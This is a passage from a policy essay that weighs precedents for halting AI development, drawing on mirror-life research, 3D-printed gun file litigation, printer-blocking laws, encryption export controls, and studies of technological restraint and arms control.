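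The record does give some reason to distrust Drexler's circle about timing. In 2006 Jacobstein wrote that productive nanosystems might take more than a decade to mature, and twenty years later there are none. But in *Engines of Creation* Drexler predicted both assemblers and machines that would rival human thought, and the second forecast has held up much better. Anyone who uses the book's forecast of assemblers to discredit warnings about AI also has to account for its forecast about thinking machines.

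AI also differs in the two respects that made gray goo easy to set aside. The technology exists, and companies sell stronger versions of it every few months, so nobody can dismiss it as a distant concern. And no equivalent of the 2004 paper has shown convincingly that developers can get what they want from AI without the abilities people fear, such as pursuing goals over long periods with little supervision. Customers now pay for those same abilities. If somebody found a way to provide what customers want without them, that would be a better argument against a halt than failed predictions about nanotechnology.

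### Mirror life

Biologists now face a version of gray goo with a much firmer scientific basis, the mirror bacterium. Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth mainly uses one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA, and some hope to use them as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

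In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that mirror bacteria would be dangerous for the same reason that mirror drugs last. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to detect reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria would struggle to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still grow on simple nutrients that have no handedness. They might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop them.

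The 38 scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules for medicine to continue. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Some of them had been working towards one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had joined a project on mirror cells that the US National Science Foundation began funding in 2019. She gave up that goal after looking into the risks, which is a clearer act of relinquishment than any in the history of assemblers.

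Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and again at conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and the University of Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. These efforts produced recommendations and professional commitments, but at the end of 2025 no treaty prohibited the work.

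Critics have mostly attacked the timing and breadth of the restriction. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor for fear that it would lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argues that research on mirror molecules is separate from making mirror organisms and should go ahead. The hardest disagreement is over a mirror ribosome, which would let chemists produce mirror proteins far more easily, perhaps including useful drugs, but would also be a large part of what a mirror cell needs. Some scientists would stop before building one, while others would stop only at a living mirror cell.

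Mirror-life research faces Drexler's first obstacle to a worldwide ban, the lack of a natural stopping point, but people are trying to agree on one anyway. They have some advantages that he did not expect for nanotechnology or AI. A mirror bacterium is easy to define, even if the last permitted step toward one is not, and chemists can pursue most of the medical benefits without making one. Its feasibility is also less doubtful than that of assemblers was, since ordinary bacteria show that the design works and a mirror image should obey the same chemistry. But it is easy to renounce an organism that nobody can yet make. The first hard test of the restriction will come when a laboratory has a working mirror ribosome and a reason to take the next step.

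## 3D printing: controlling files and general-purpose machines

Scientists still have time to debate whether to forbid mirror bacteria, because nobody can make one yet. Governments didn't have that time with printed guns. When the US State Department objected to the first well-known design in May 2013, people had already downloaded it more than 100,000 times. Those who say halting AI is impossible often have something like this in mind, since a published model is just as hard to withdraw.

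American authorities have since tried to control gun designs, the kits that people finish at home and, most recently, the printers. They seem to have had the most success with kits, which companies have to manufacture and ship.

### Why the argument is about guns

A 3D printer can make a toy, an artificial limb or an aircraft part, depending on the design file. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some now cost a few hundred dollars. No serious proposal would ban 3D printing, because almost everything people do with it is harmless.

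Guns are a special problem because American gun law relies heavily on checks made when a gun is sold. A licensed dealer checks the buyer's background and records the gun's serial number, which police can use to trace a gun found at a crime scene. Someone who makes a gun at home skips both steps, which federal law generally allows if the gun is for the maker's own use. Police and journalists call guns without serial numbers "ghost guns".

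People made guns at home long before 3D printing, but they needed tools and some skill with metal. Printing reduces the skill required, and people anywhere can download the design files. Lawfare pointed out that this includes people in countries with strict gun laws.

### The State Department and Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed is a Texas organisation that the activist Cody Wilson co-founded to give people access to guns without government permission. In late 2012 it began posting free design files, and in 2013 it added the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down while officials reviewed them.

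The Department relied on its arms export rules, which cover technical information about weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Because foreigners could download the files, officials treated posting them online as exporting them, which required advance approval. Breaking the rules could mean a fine of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison. Defense Distributed removed the files as ordered and applied for approval. The government took two years to refuse most of the requests, and during that time anyone could still download copies from The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

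The dispute in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* was over unrestricted worldwide download of files for printing guns. Davis (2016) explained that Americans could lawfully make the guns, and that sharing the files only with Americans would also have been lawful. The restriction was therefore narrower than the ban on printed guns that people sometimes describe.

Judge Davis was writing for two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel. They refused Defense Distributed's request to suspend the export rule until the courts decided whether it violated the right to free speech. They reasoned that wrongly keeping the rule in place would temporarily take away Defense Distributed's freedom to publish, while any files published during a wrongful suspension would stay online even if the government later won.

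Defense Distributed objected that this was absurd, because its files were already on The Pirate Bay. The majority answered that Defense Distributed had new designs waiting that nobody else had yet. This is a good reply to the claim that restriction is pointless once a technology is "out", because only a particular set of files had got out. The third judge, Edith Jones, disagreed. She wrote that in nearly forty years of export controls the Department had never before used these rules against an internet posting, and that her colleagues had let it censor lawful speech without asking whether the Constitution allowed it.

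The courts never answered that question, because the Trump administration settled the case. Under the settlement, announced in July 2018, it agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files and paid nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the change hours before it was due to take full effect. Defense Distributed then took orders through its website and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

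Lasnik ruled in November 2019 that the State Department had acted unlawfully when it lifted the restriction. Two months later the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which are generally looser. After the states objected, Commerce kept a licence requirement for posting files on the open internet if they were ready to load into a machine that would make a gun or its main regulated part. Another Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the files to Commerce's rules in March 2020. An appeals court overturned his order in April 2021, ruling that Congress had not allowed courts to review that kind of decision.

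A careful publisher can still distribute files under the resulting restriction. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020, according to Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. It now sends files through encrypted transfers and screens its customers, turning away people outside the United States.

It's hard to say what eight years of orders and lawsuits achieved. They kept one organisation from freely publishing its newer designs, and they may have discouraged others. But a loose network of designers, many of them anonymous, went on to publish their own. Designing a gun takes a computer, a printer and some knowledge, so many people could still take the place of the best-known publisher after an order against it.

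### State bans and the free-speech question

New Jersey went further than the federal government in November 2018 by making it a crime to give anyone in the state files that could program a printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient was a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had already sued over a warning letter from the state's attorney general, and they then challenged the new law too. After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, a federal appeals court ruled against them on 12 February 2026.

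The plaintiffs argued that all computer code is speech. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous court, rejected this. Some code expresses ideas, as when one programmer shows another how a method works. But code that only makes a machine do something, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. She argued that the ability to convey information is not enough, because robbing a bank may also be an excellent way to teach someone how to do it. A court should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use it and for what purpose.

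The Third Circuit left New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files in place, a result that Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, called a significant victory for the state. But the judges did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, including plain text about federal gun laws, without explaining which ones the state prohibited or what ideas they expressed. A lower court had offered it a chance to supply those details, and it declined. A publisher whose complaint included them might still win.

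The Supreme Court may decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or only code with further signs of expression. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked it to rule on this question in August 2026. The justices had not yet agreed to take the case when Josh C reported the request in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

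Other states have chosen different targets. California allows lawsuits against people who distribute gun-making code to unlicensed recipients, and has made it a crime to help someone else manufacture guns unlawfully (California Department of Justice, 2025). In May 2026, Colorado made it illegal to print guns and certain parts. Early drafts of the bill also prohibited distributing digital instructions, but the version the governor signed was much narrower, according to The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law*.

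Since 2015, it has been a crime in the Australian state of New South Wales to possess a digital blueprint for printing a gun without a licence to manufacture guns, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The law covers people who download a file from a foreign website, whom New Jersey's rule on distribution would miss. But the police still have to find the file, and they rarely have grounds to search the computer of someone they don't already suspect of a crime. The law probably does more to deter ordinary people and help prosecutors than to reduce the number of copies in the world.

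### Kits and the Supreme Court

Most of the early growth in ghost guns came from kits rather than printing. The kits contained nearly everything a buyer needed to complete a gun at home. The companies selling them argued that an unfinished gun was not legally a firearm, so they could sell it without a serial number or a background check.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates gun sales, changed its definition of a firearm. The new definition, quoted in The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Found a Gun It Doesn’t Like*, includes any parts kit that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working gun. Sellers of such kits need a licence and must add serial numbers and check their customers, as they would for a finished gun.

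Kit makers, gun owners and gun-rights groups sued, arguing that Congress had defined "firearm" in 1968 and that the agency had no power to add to the definition. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, such as calling a flat-packed table a table. He concluded that at least some kits were so complete that they plainly counted as weapons under the 1968 law. This was enough to defeat the challengers because they had attacked the rule as a whole, and the Court left harder cases for later.

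Some of those cases are already under way. The Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed have asked a Texas court to strike down the rule on grounds that the Supreme Court did not consider. In a statement carried by Legal Reader's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule*, the Foundation called the rule "a practical ban on the private manufacture of firearms". That is an exaggeration, because the rule puts conditions on the businesses that sell kits, and a private person may still make a gun for personal use where state law allows it.

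The rule's main weakness is that a person who prints the regulated part from a file doesn't need a kit, so stricter control of kits gives people a reason to switch to printing. This substitution would be harmful because the buyer would still end up with an untraceable gun.

### What police have recovered

American police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Lieb takes these figures from a Justice Department study and notes that it does not break out how many of the guns came from 3D printers. The total is therefore not a count of printed guns, though people on both sides of the argument use it as one. Some of the seventeenfold increase probably reflects police learning to recognise and report privately made guns.

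Partial evidence suggests that kits long supplied most of these guns and that printing is catching up. Polymer80, a Nevada company, was the best-known kit maker. When Los Angeles sued it in 2021, the city said that in the previous year its police had recovered more than 700 guns made with the company's parts. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, gathered figures from about 20 city police departments, which recovered roughly 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. The number is still small compared with the national total, but it grew roughly tenfold in four years. That growth is consistent with a shift from kits to printing, although printers also became cheaper and designs improved over the same years.

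The trend in ghost guns has reversed in California, which also restricted kits in 2022. The number that police recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025 and is down 37% since 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The governor's office presents this as a success for the state's gun laws. But gun homicides also fell by 19% in 2025, so ghost guns may have declined along with gun crime in general. Polymer80 also agreed to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California when it settled the Los Angeles lawsuit in 2023, and it reportedly closed the following year. A statewide count can't separate the effects of the laws and the lawsuits.

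I expect the kit rules did some good, since they took a convenient product away from people who could not pass a background check.

They had less effect on the overall supply of guns to criminals, who have other sources. The same state figures show that 42% of the guns California police recovered and traced in 2025 came originally from dealers in other states.

Printed guns also fit the false-alarm argument poorly. For years after 2013 the warnings looked overblown, because the Liberator was a single-shot gun and a criminal could easily get something better. Designs improved, and in 2024 someone killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York with a gun that police say was probably printed. Anyone who dismissed the danger in 2016 because little had happened was judging the technology by its first crude version.

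### Printers that refuse

Legislators have recently begun trying to regulate the printers themselves. In May 2026 New York became the first state to pass a law that could require printers to include software that recognises gun parts and blocks their printing. Experts must first study whether this is possible. According to Lieb, the requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the experts decide that the technology isn't ready.

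California followed on 26 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2047, one of the gun bills listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The law requires gun-blocking software on 3D printers, but only after several steps, which *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) describes. ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, must first publish a standard for the software. The state's Department of Justice must then find that the standard shows the technology to be feasible, after which it has up to two years to write the rules. Sellers have to comply a year later. If ASTM publishes nothing by 1 July 2029, the Department can stop looking for one and the requirement may never take effect. Legislators also weakened the bill by removing fines of up to $25,000 per violation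 and a public list of approved printers from earlier drafts.

Two states have passed laws to make 3D printers block firearm printing, but neither law yet requires manufacturers to block anything. California's also won't apply to existing printers, according to Tom's Hardware's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*.

The software could compare each design with a library of known gun parts, or use a trained model to judge whether a shape looks like one. A library will miss altered designs. A model can catch more of them, but it will also block harmless tubes and brackets. Because gun parts are such a small share of what people print, the software would need an extremely low error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the software catches them all but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It would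 block about 10,000 harmless jobs to stop those 100.

An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. The Association of 3D Printing supports the laws, but its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb "it's not going to work" and called the legislation mostly a political statement. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier compares the idea to the locks that media companies put on digital music and films. In both cases, someone is trying to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing that its owner wants it to do.

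Blocking software has worked better for banknotes. Many photocopiers and image-editing programs refuse to copy them, because central banks print special patterns on their notes for machines to recognise and the number of different notes is limited. Gun designers have no reason to mark their files. Software that blocks gun files might therefore stop a teenager with an ordinary printer, even if it never stops a determined adult. That could still help the police, but the benefit would have to justify the burden on millions of people who print other things.

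### Encryption in the 1990s

The State Department had earlier used the same export rules to restrict encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments were once almost its only users, but academic researchers invented a much more practical form in the 1970s, and businesses later needed it for online payments. American intelligence officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications, so the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export.

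People found some ingenious ways around the restrictions. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls but let the government unlock them with legal permission. Like the new printer laws, it was an attempt to build a restriction into a machine. Companies and civil-liberties groups opposed it, and the government abandoned it in 1996.

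Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, judges that the export controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. They delayed ordinary users but did much less to stop the people they were meant for, because motivated users, probably the ones intelligence agencies worried about most, could get strong encryption anyway. American software companies also lost customers to foreign rivals. Some products included deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, which left security flaws that experts were still finding decades later.

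Krause's review of the cases shows that the courts did less than the usual account claims, which is that judges ended the controls by ruling that code is speech. In *Bernstein*, an appeals court sided with a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, but withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger*, another court held that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. By then the government had itself removed most of the restrictions, under pressure from the industry as well as the courts.

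Commercial pressure is the main difference between encryption and gun files. Banks, shops and software companies all needed strong encryption, and it made people safer, while no large industry needs printable guns. This may be why restrictions on gun files have lasted despite the leaks, while the controls on encryption collapsed once they became expensive. AI is more like encryption, because many companies and researchers build on published models and would fight a rule against them.

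### Design files and open weights

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights gives up control of them, much as Defense Distributed did with the files for the Liberator. Davis's comparison of the two possible mistakes applies here too. A government that delays publication to test a model can still allow it later, but it can't undo a publication that turns out to be dangerous. Delay keeps people from using the model in the meantime, so the comparison is a better argument for checks before release than for a permanent ban.

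A gun design, however, describes one object, whereas an open-weight model can write a letter, correct a program or help with a cyberattack, which makes it more like the printer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which is roughly what New York wants printers to do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for people getting around the refusals and fix the problem. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to remove many of the refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Open weights therefore combine the features that make design files and printers hardest to control, since the file is easy to copy and its owner can remove the safeguards.

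Small downloaded models run on a laptop, but the largest need several specialised chips that cost far more than a 3D printer. The cost keeps many hobbyists from running the best open-weight models at home. It is much less of an obstacle to a company or a criminal group, which can rent the hardware.

Gun designs differ from frontier AI models most clearly in who can produce them. New gun designs kept appearing after 2013 because a skilled amateur could make one, but no household has the chips to train a frontier model. To prevent the next model, a government would have to stop a few very large projects before the file existed, but wouldn't need to chase copies online. Vermeer similarly concludes from four historical cases that governments find physical assets much easier to control than information. He thinks a system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI if AI is very dangerous,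 expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, and he advises caution about copying the approach taken to encryption.

So the failure to recall gun files is poor evidence that a halt on training would fail, though it is good evidence that models already published cannot be recalled. A halt would leave them in circulation, and people would keep modifying them, though they lag behind the best private models. Companies would also still hold the weights of their unpublished models, and a single theft could make one of those impossible to recall too.

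American free-speech law might also treat the two kinds of restriction differently. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the New Jersey ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, but only where judges find the code expressive. Nobody can read a model's weights as an argument or an explanation, so under Krause's test they look mostly functional. A researcher could reply that scientists publish weights so that colleagues can study them, much as Bernstein wanted other mathematicians to examine his code. A ban on publishing weights would probably face years of litigation over whether they are expressive. A limit on training would be easier to defend, because it would restrict what a company does with its data centre before there is anything to publish.

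## What separates restrictions that held from those that failed

American authorities have had more success restricting gun kits than gun files, and biologists have mostly obeyed limits that required little sacrifice. Restrictions therefore seem to work best on physical goods and when people have to give up little, but a few famous cases can fit many explanations. Several researchers have compared more technologies. How they chose their cases matters as much as what they found, because a list of successes can't show how often restrictions fail.

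### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects examples of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The abandoned projects include Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. By Maas's count, governments began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

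Maas searched for cases of restraint, so his catalogue doesn't show how common restraint is. Much of the catalogue also has little to do with caution. Nobody held back the flying shuttle out of fear, and France's hovertrains ended because of conflicts of interest among officials. Maas finds only a few cases in which people stopped because of risks, treaties, their country's reputation or public pressure, which leaves a much shorter list for the precedent argument. The full catalogue is better evidence against the idea that somebody always builds a useful technology soon after it becomes possible.

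Maas also finds that one country or organisation could hold back more easily when the technology needed many years of work, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. The reward from developing assemblers is highly uncertain, which may be why they needed no ban.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives a narrower list, based on her own guesses, of valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. It includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking, new recreational drugs and much medical research. One example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators did not allow human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

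Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, and no rule prevented the work. She also suspects that people who discuss AI treat any pressure as irresistible and dismiss any delay that isn't permanent.

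Fracking is a weaker example of restraint. Several European countries and a few American states banned it, while companies elsewhere in the United States used it to make the country the world's largest producer of oil and gas. The bans may have satisfied people worried about their own groundwater, but they stopped fracking only locally, so they are not examples of restraining a technology worldwide.

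### What restraint cost

A restriction is more impressive if people gave up something valuable. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looked for cases where somebody seemed to have a strong incentive to use a technology but didn't. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the lessons. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value given up.

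Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has tried it on a large scale. Climate scientists and campaigners blocked even small experiments, partly because the method hadn't been shown to be safe, although showing that would have required experiments. The taboo depended heavily on a small community. After a prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. The taboo has since weakened further, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

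Most of the damage expected from warming has not happened yet, so governments have had little immediate reason to deploy geoengineering. The lack of research is better evidence of restraint, because the delay in damage does less to explain it.

Nuclear power was already an industry when the main restrictions arrived. Italy banned it after a referendum, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. High interest rates, slower growth in demand for electricity and poor management also hurt the industry, so regulation was probably not the only cause of its decline. Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development, as happened with nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly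 constant fraction. Once companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost then discouraged new orders.

In a human challenge trial, researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers rather than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines through ordinary trials. The ethics boards that must approve medical research have lopsided incentives, because people will blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. Challenge trials are still legal, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

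The estimates of value are very rough. For nuclear power, AI Impacts gives $1 billion to $10 billion a year in its table but tens of billions in its summary. For covid challenge trials, it gives $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the table, but "billions or trillions" and "many thousands" of lives in the summary.

Most of the value given up in these three cases would have gone to the public. A vaccine that arrives a month early may be worth a trillion dollars to the world, but Pfizer could not have collected anywhere near that much. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and can't say whether the temptation was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. A restriction whose losses fall mostly on the public is easier to keep than one that costs society less but takes billions from a single company, because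 that company will fight it.

### What makes arms control work

Weapons are harder to restrict, since a government that gives one up may lose a war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some states cheated or the restraint later collapsed.

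In their account, states want to limit a weapon when it seems horrible compared with its military value. They can limit it when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, states can see whether their rivals are complying, and few countries need to agree. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than chemical ones, but they are decisive, so the countries that have them keep them.

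Many successful bans cover weapons that were not very useful. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, but armies gave up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Giving up poison gas is a bigger sacrifice, because even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. Most states have nevertheless refrained from using it in war. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation does more than law to keep such weapons from being used. Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, for example, used gas against his own people, who couldn't retaliate with gas.

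Simple prohibitions did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Between the world wars, governments agreed that a submarine should not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. A submarine that surfaced to follow this rule lost its main protection, and navies soon stopped following it in the Second World War. Rules on bombing cities failed in a similar way. Complicated agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted longer, probably because they had only two main parties and limited weapons in peacetime.

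Rules for new weapons are particularly easy to get wrong. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans describe what a weapon is meant to do and avoid technical details that will change.

Their explanation fits the history well, but they built it from that history, so the fit is not an independent test. The cases also influenced one another, so counting each as a separate success overstates the evidence. The ancient taboo on poison made it easier to ban chemical weapons, and the treaty on land mines probably helped campaigners win one on cluster munitions.

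### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, chose their cases more systematically. They listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with, including those no one had managed to limit. They divided the histories of technologies that had changed greatly into periods, which gave 29 episodes in all.

Nearly every military technology has a civilian version. Vaynman and Volpe rated technologies on how easily an outsider can tell the two versions apart and how widely armies and the economy use them. If the versions look alike, inspectors need close access to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, that access will expose many unrelated military and commercial secrets. A government can usually tolerate one of these problems, but when it faces both, it can't accept the inspections needed to make an agreement trustworthy.

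| | Niche use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects (2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements possible with limited inspection (16, including warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection (6, including nuclear technology) | Agreements nearly always fail (5, including drones and cyber weapons) |

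Rockets show how a change in the technology can make an agreement possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Space rockets and missiles looked alike and used the same launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance, so they stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

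Satellites, by contrast, became harder to restrict. Early ones had few uses, and their purposes were easy to identify. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites for many other things. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet negotiators wanted an agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless.

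Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But most of it sits in isolated facilities, so inspectors can visit without learning much about the rest of a country's army or industry. Many governments have therefore accepted inspections that they would not allow in an ordinary factory.

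The study has its own weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and the group with the best prospects contains only two episodes. They count the one treaty in the worst group, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their theory because it lacks verification, which makes the theory hard to refute. They looked mainly at whether states reached agreements and on what terms, and an agreement is only a first step towards restraint. They also left out components and general-purpose technologies such as microprocessors and electricity. No arms control treaty limits these, but governments rarely had a reason to want one.

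### The case everyone studies

Nuclear weapons receive far more attention than most other examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review shows what scholars have concluded, but these works are about one technology, so they don't count as 43 separate cases.

Vermeer compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI and because they differ in useful ways. This selection suits his purpose, but it doesn't show how often restrictions succeed. The internet is barely a test of restriction, because governments wanted it to spread.

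President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, as Vermeer notes, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Dozens more could have built them. Ten is a low number for a weapon so useful to its owner, though Kennedy's fear is not a reliable estimate of what would have happened without restrictions. Inspections and controls on materials helped, and so did American promises to defend allies, which gave countries such as West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

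Agreement also depended on who would benefit, since a country has reason to refuse a restriction that preserves its rival's lead, even if inspections would work. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports one group's view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

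Vermeer considers shared norms more important. In 1979 American intelligence officials began talking openly with academics about encryption, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research. The agreement broke down as businesses came to need strong encryption. He concludes that restrictions last when the people involved agree on why they are necessary. That is plausible, but people agree more easily when a restriction burdens them little, and four cases are too few to tell whether the agreement or the light burden came first.

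### An affordable substitute: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is perhaps the best example of governments removing a valuable product from a large, established market. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer above Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Protocol two years later. It originally required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they later strengthened it. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries did so by 2010, with money from a shared fund.

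People wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and few cared whether CFCs were used to provide them. Substitutes could therefore remove most of the harm without removing the benefit, but not all of them were ready in advance. DuPont, the largest producer, had worked on alternatives in the 1970s and largely dropped them around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 as regulation became more likely. The alternatives cost more than CFCs, so DuPont needed a rule that also bound its competitors. Companies had to believe they could make substitutes at an acceptable price, and the Montreal Protocol then gave them a reason to do it.

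The Protocol had other advantages. A small number of companies made most CFCs, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Some of the substitutes for CFCs strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

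### The sceptics' case

Legal critics of bans on science object that legislators often define the forbidden thing badly, a problem that doesn't depend on progress being unstoppable. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, at least 26 American states considered bills on human cloning, with at least 14 different definitions. The wording in five of them could have covered identical twins. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, approved a restriction on genetically modified organisms that described DNA as a protein.

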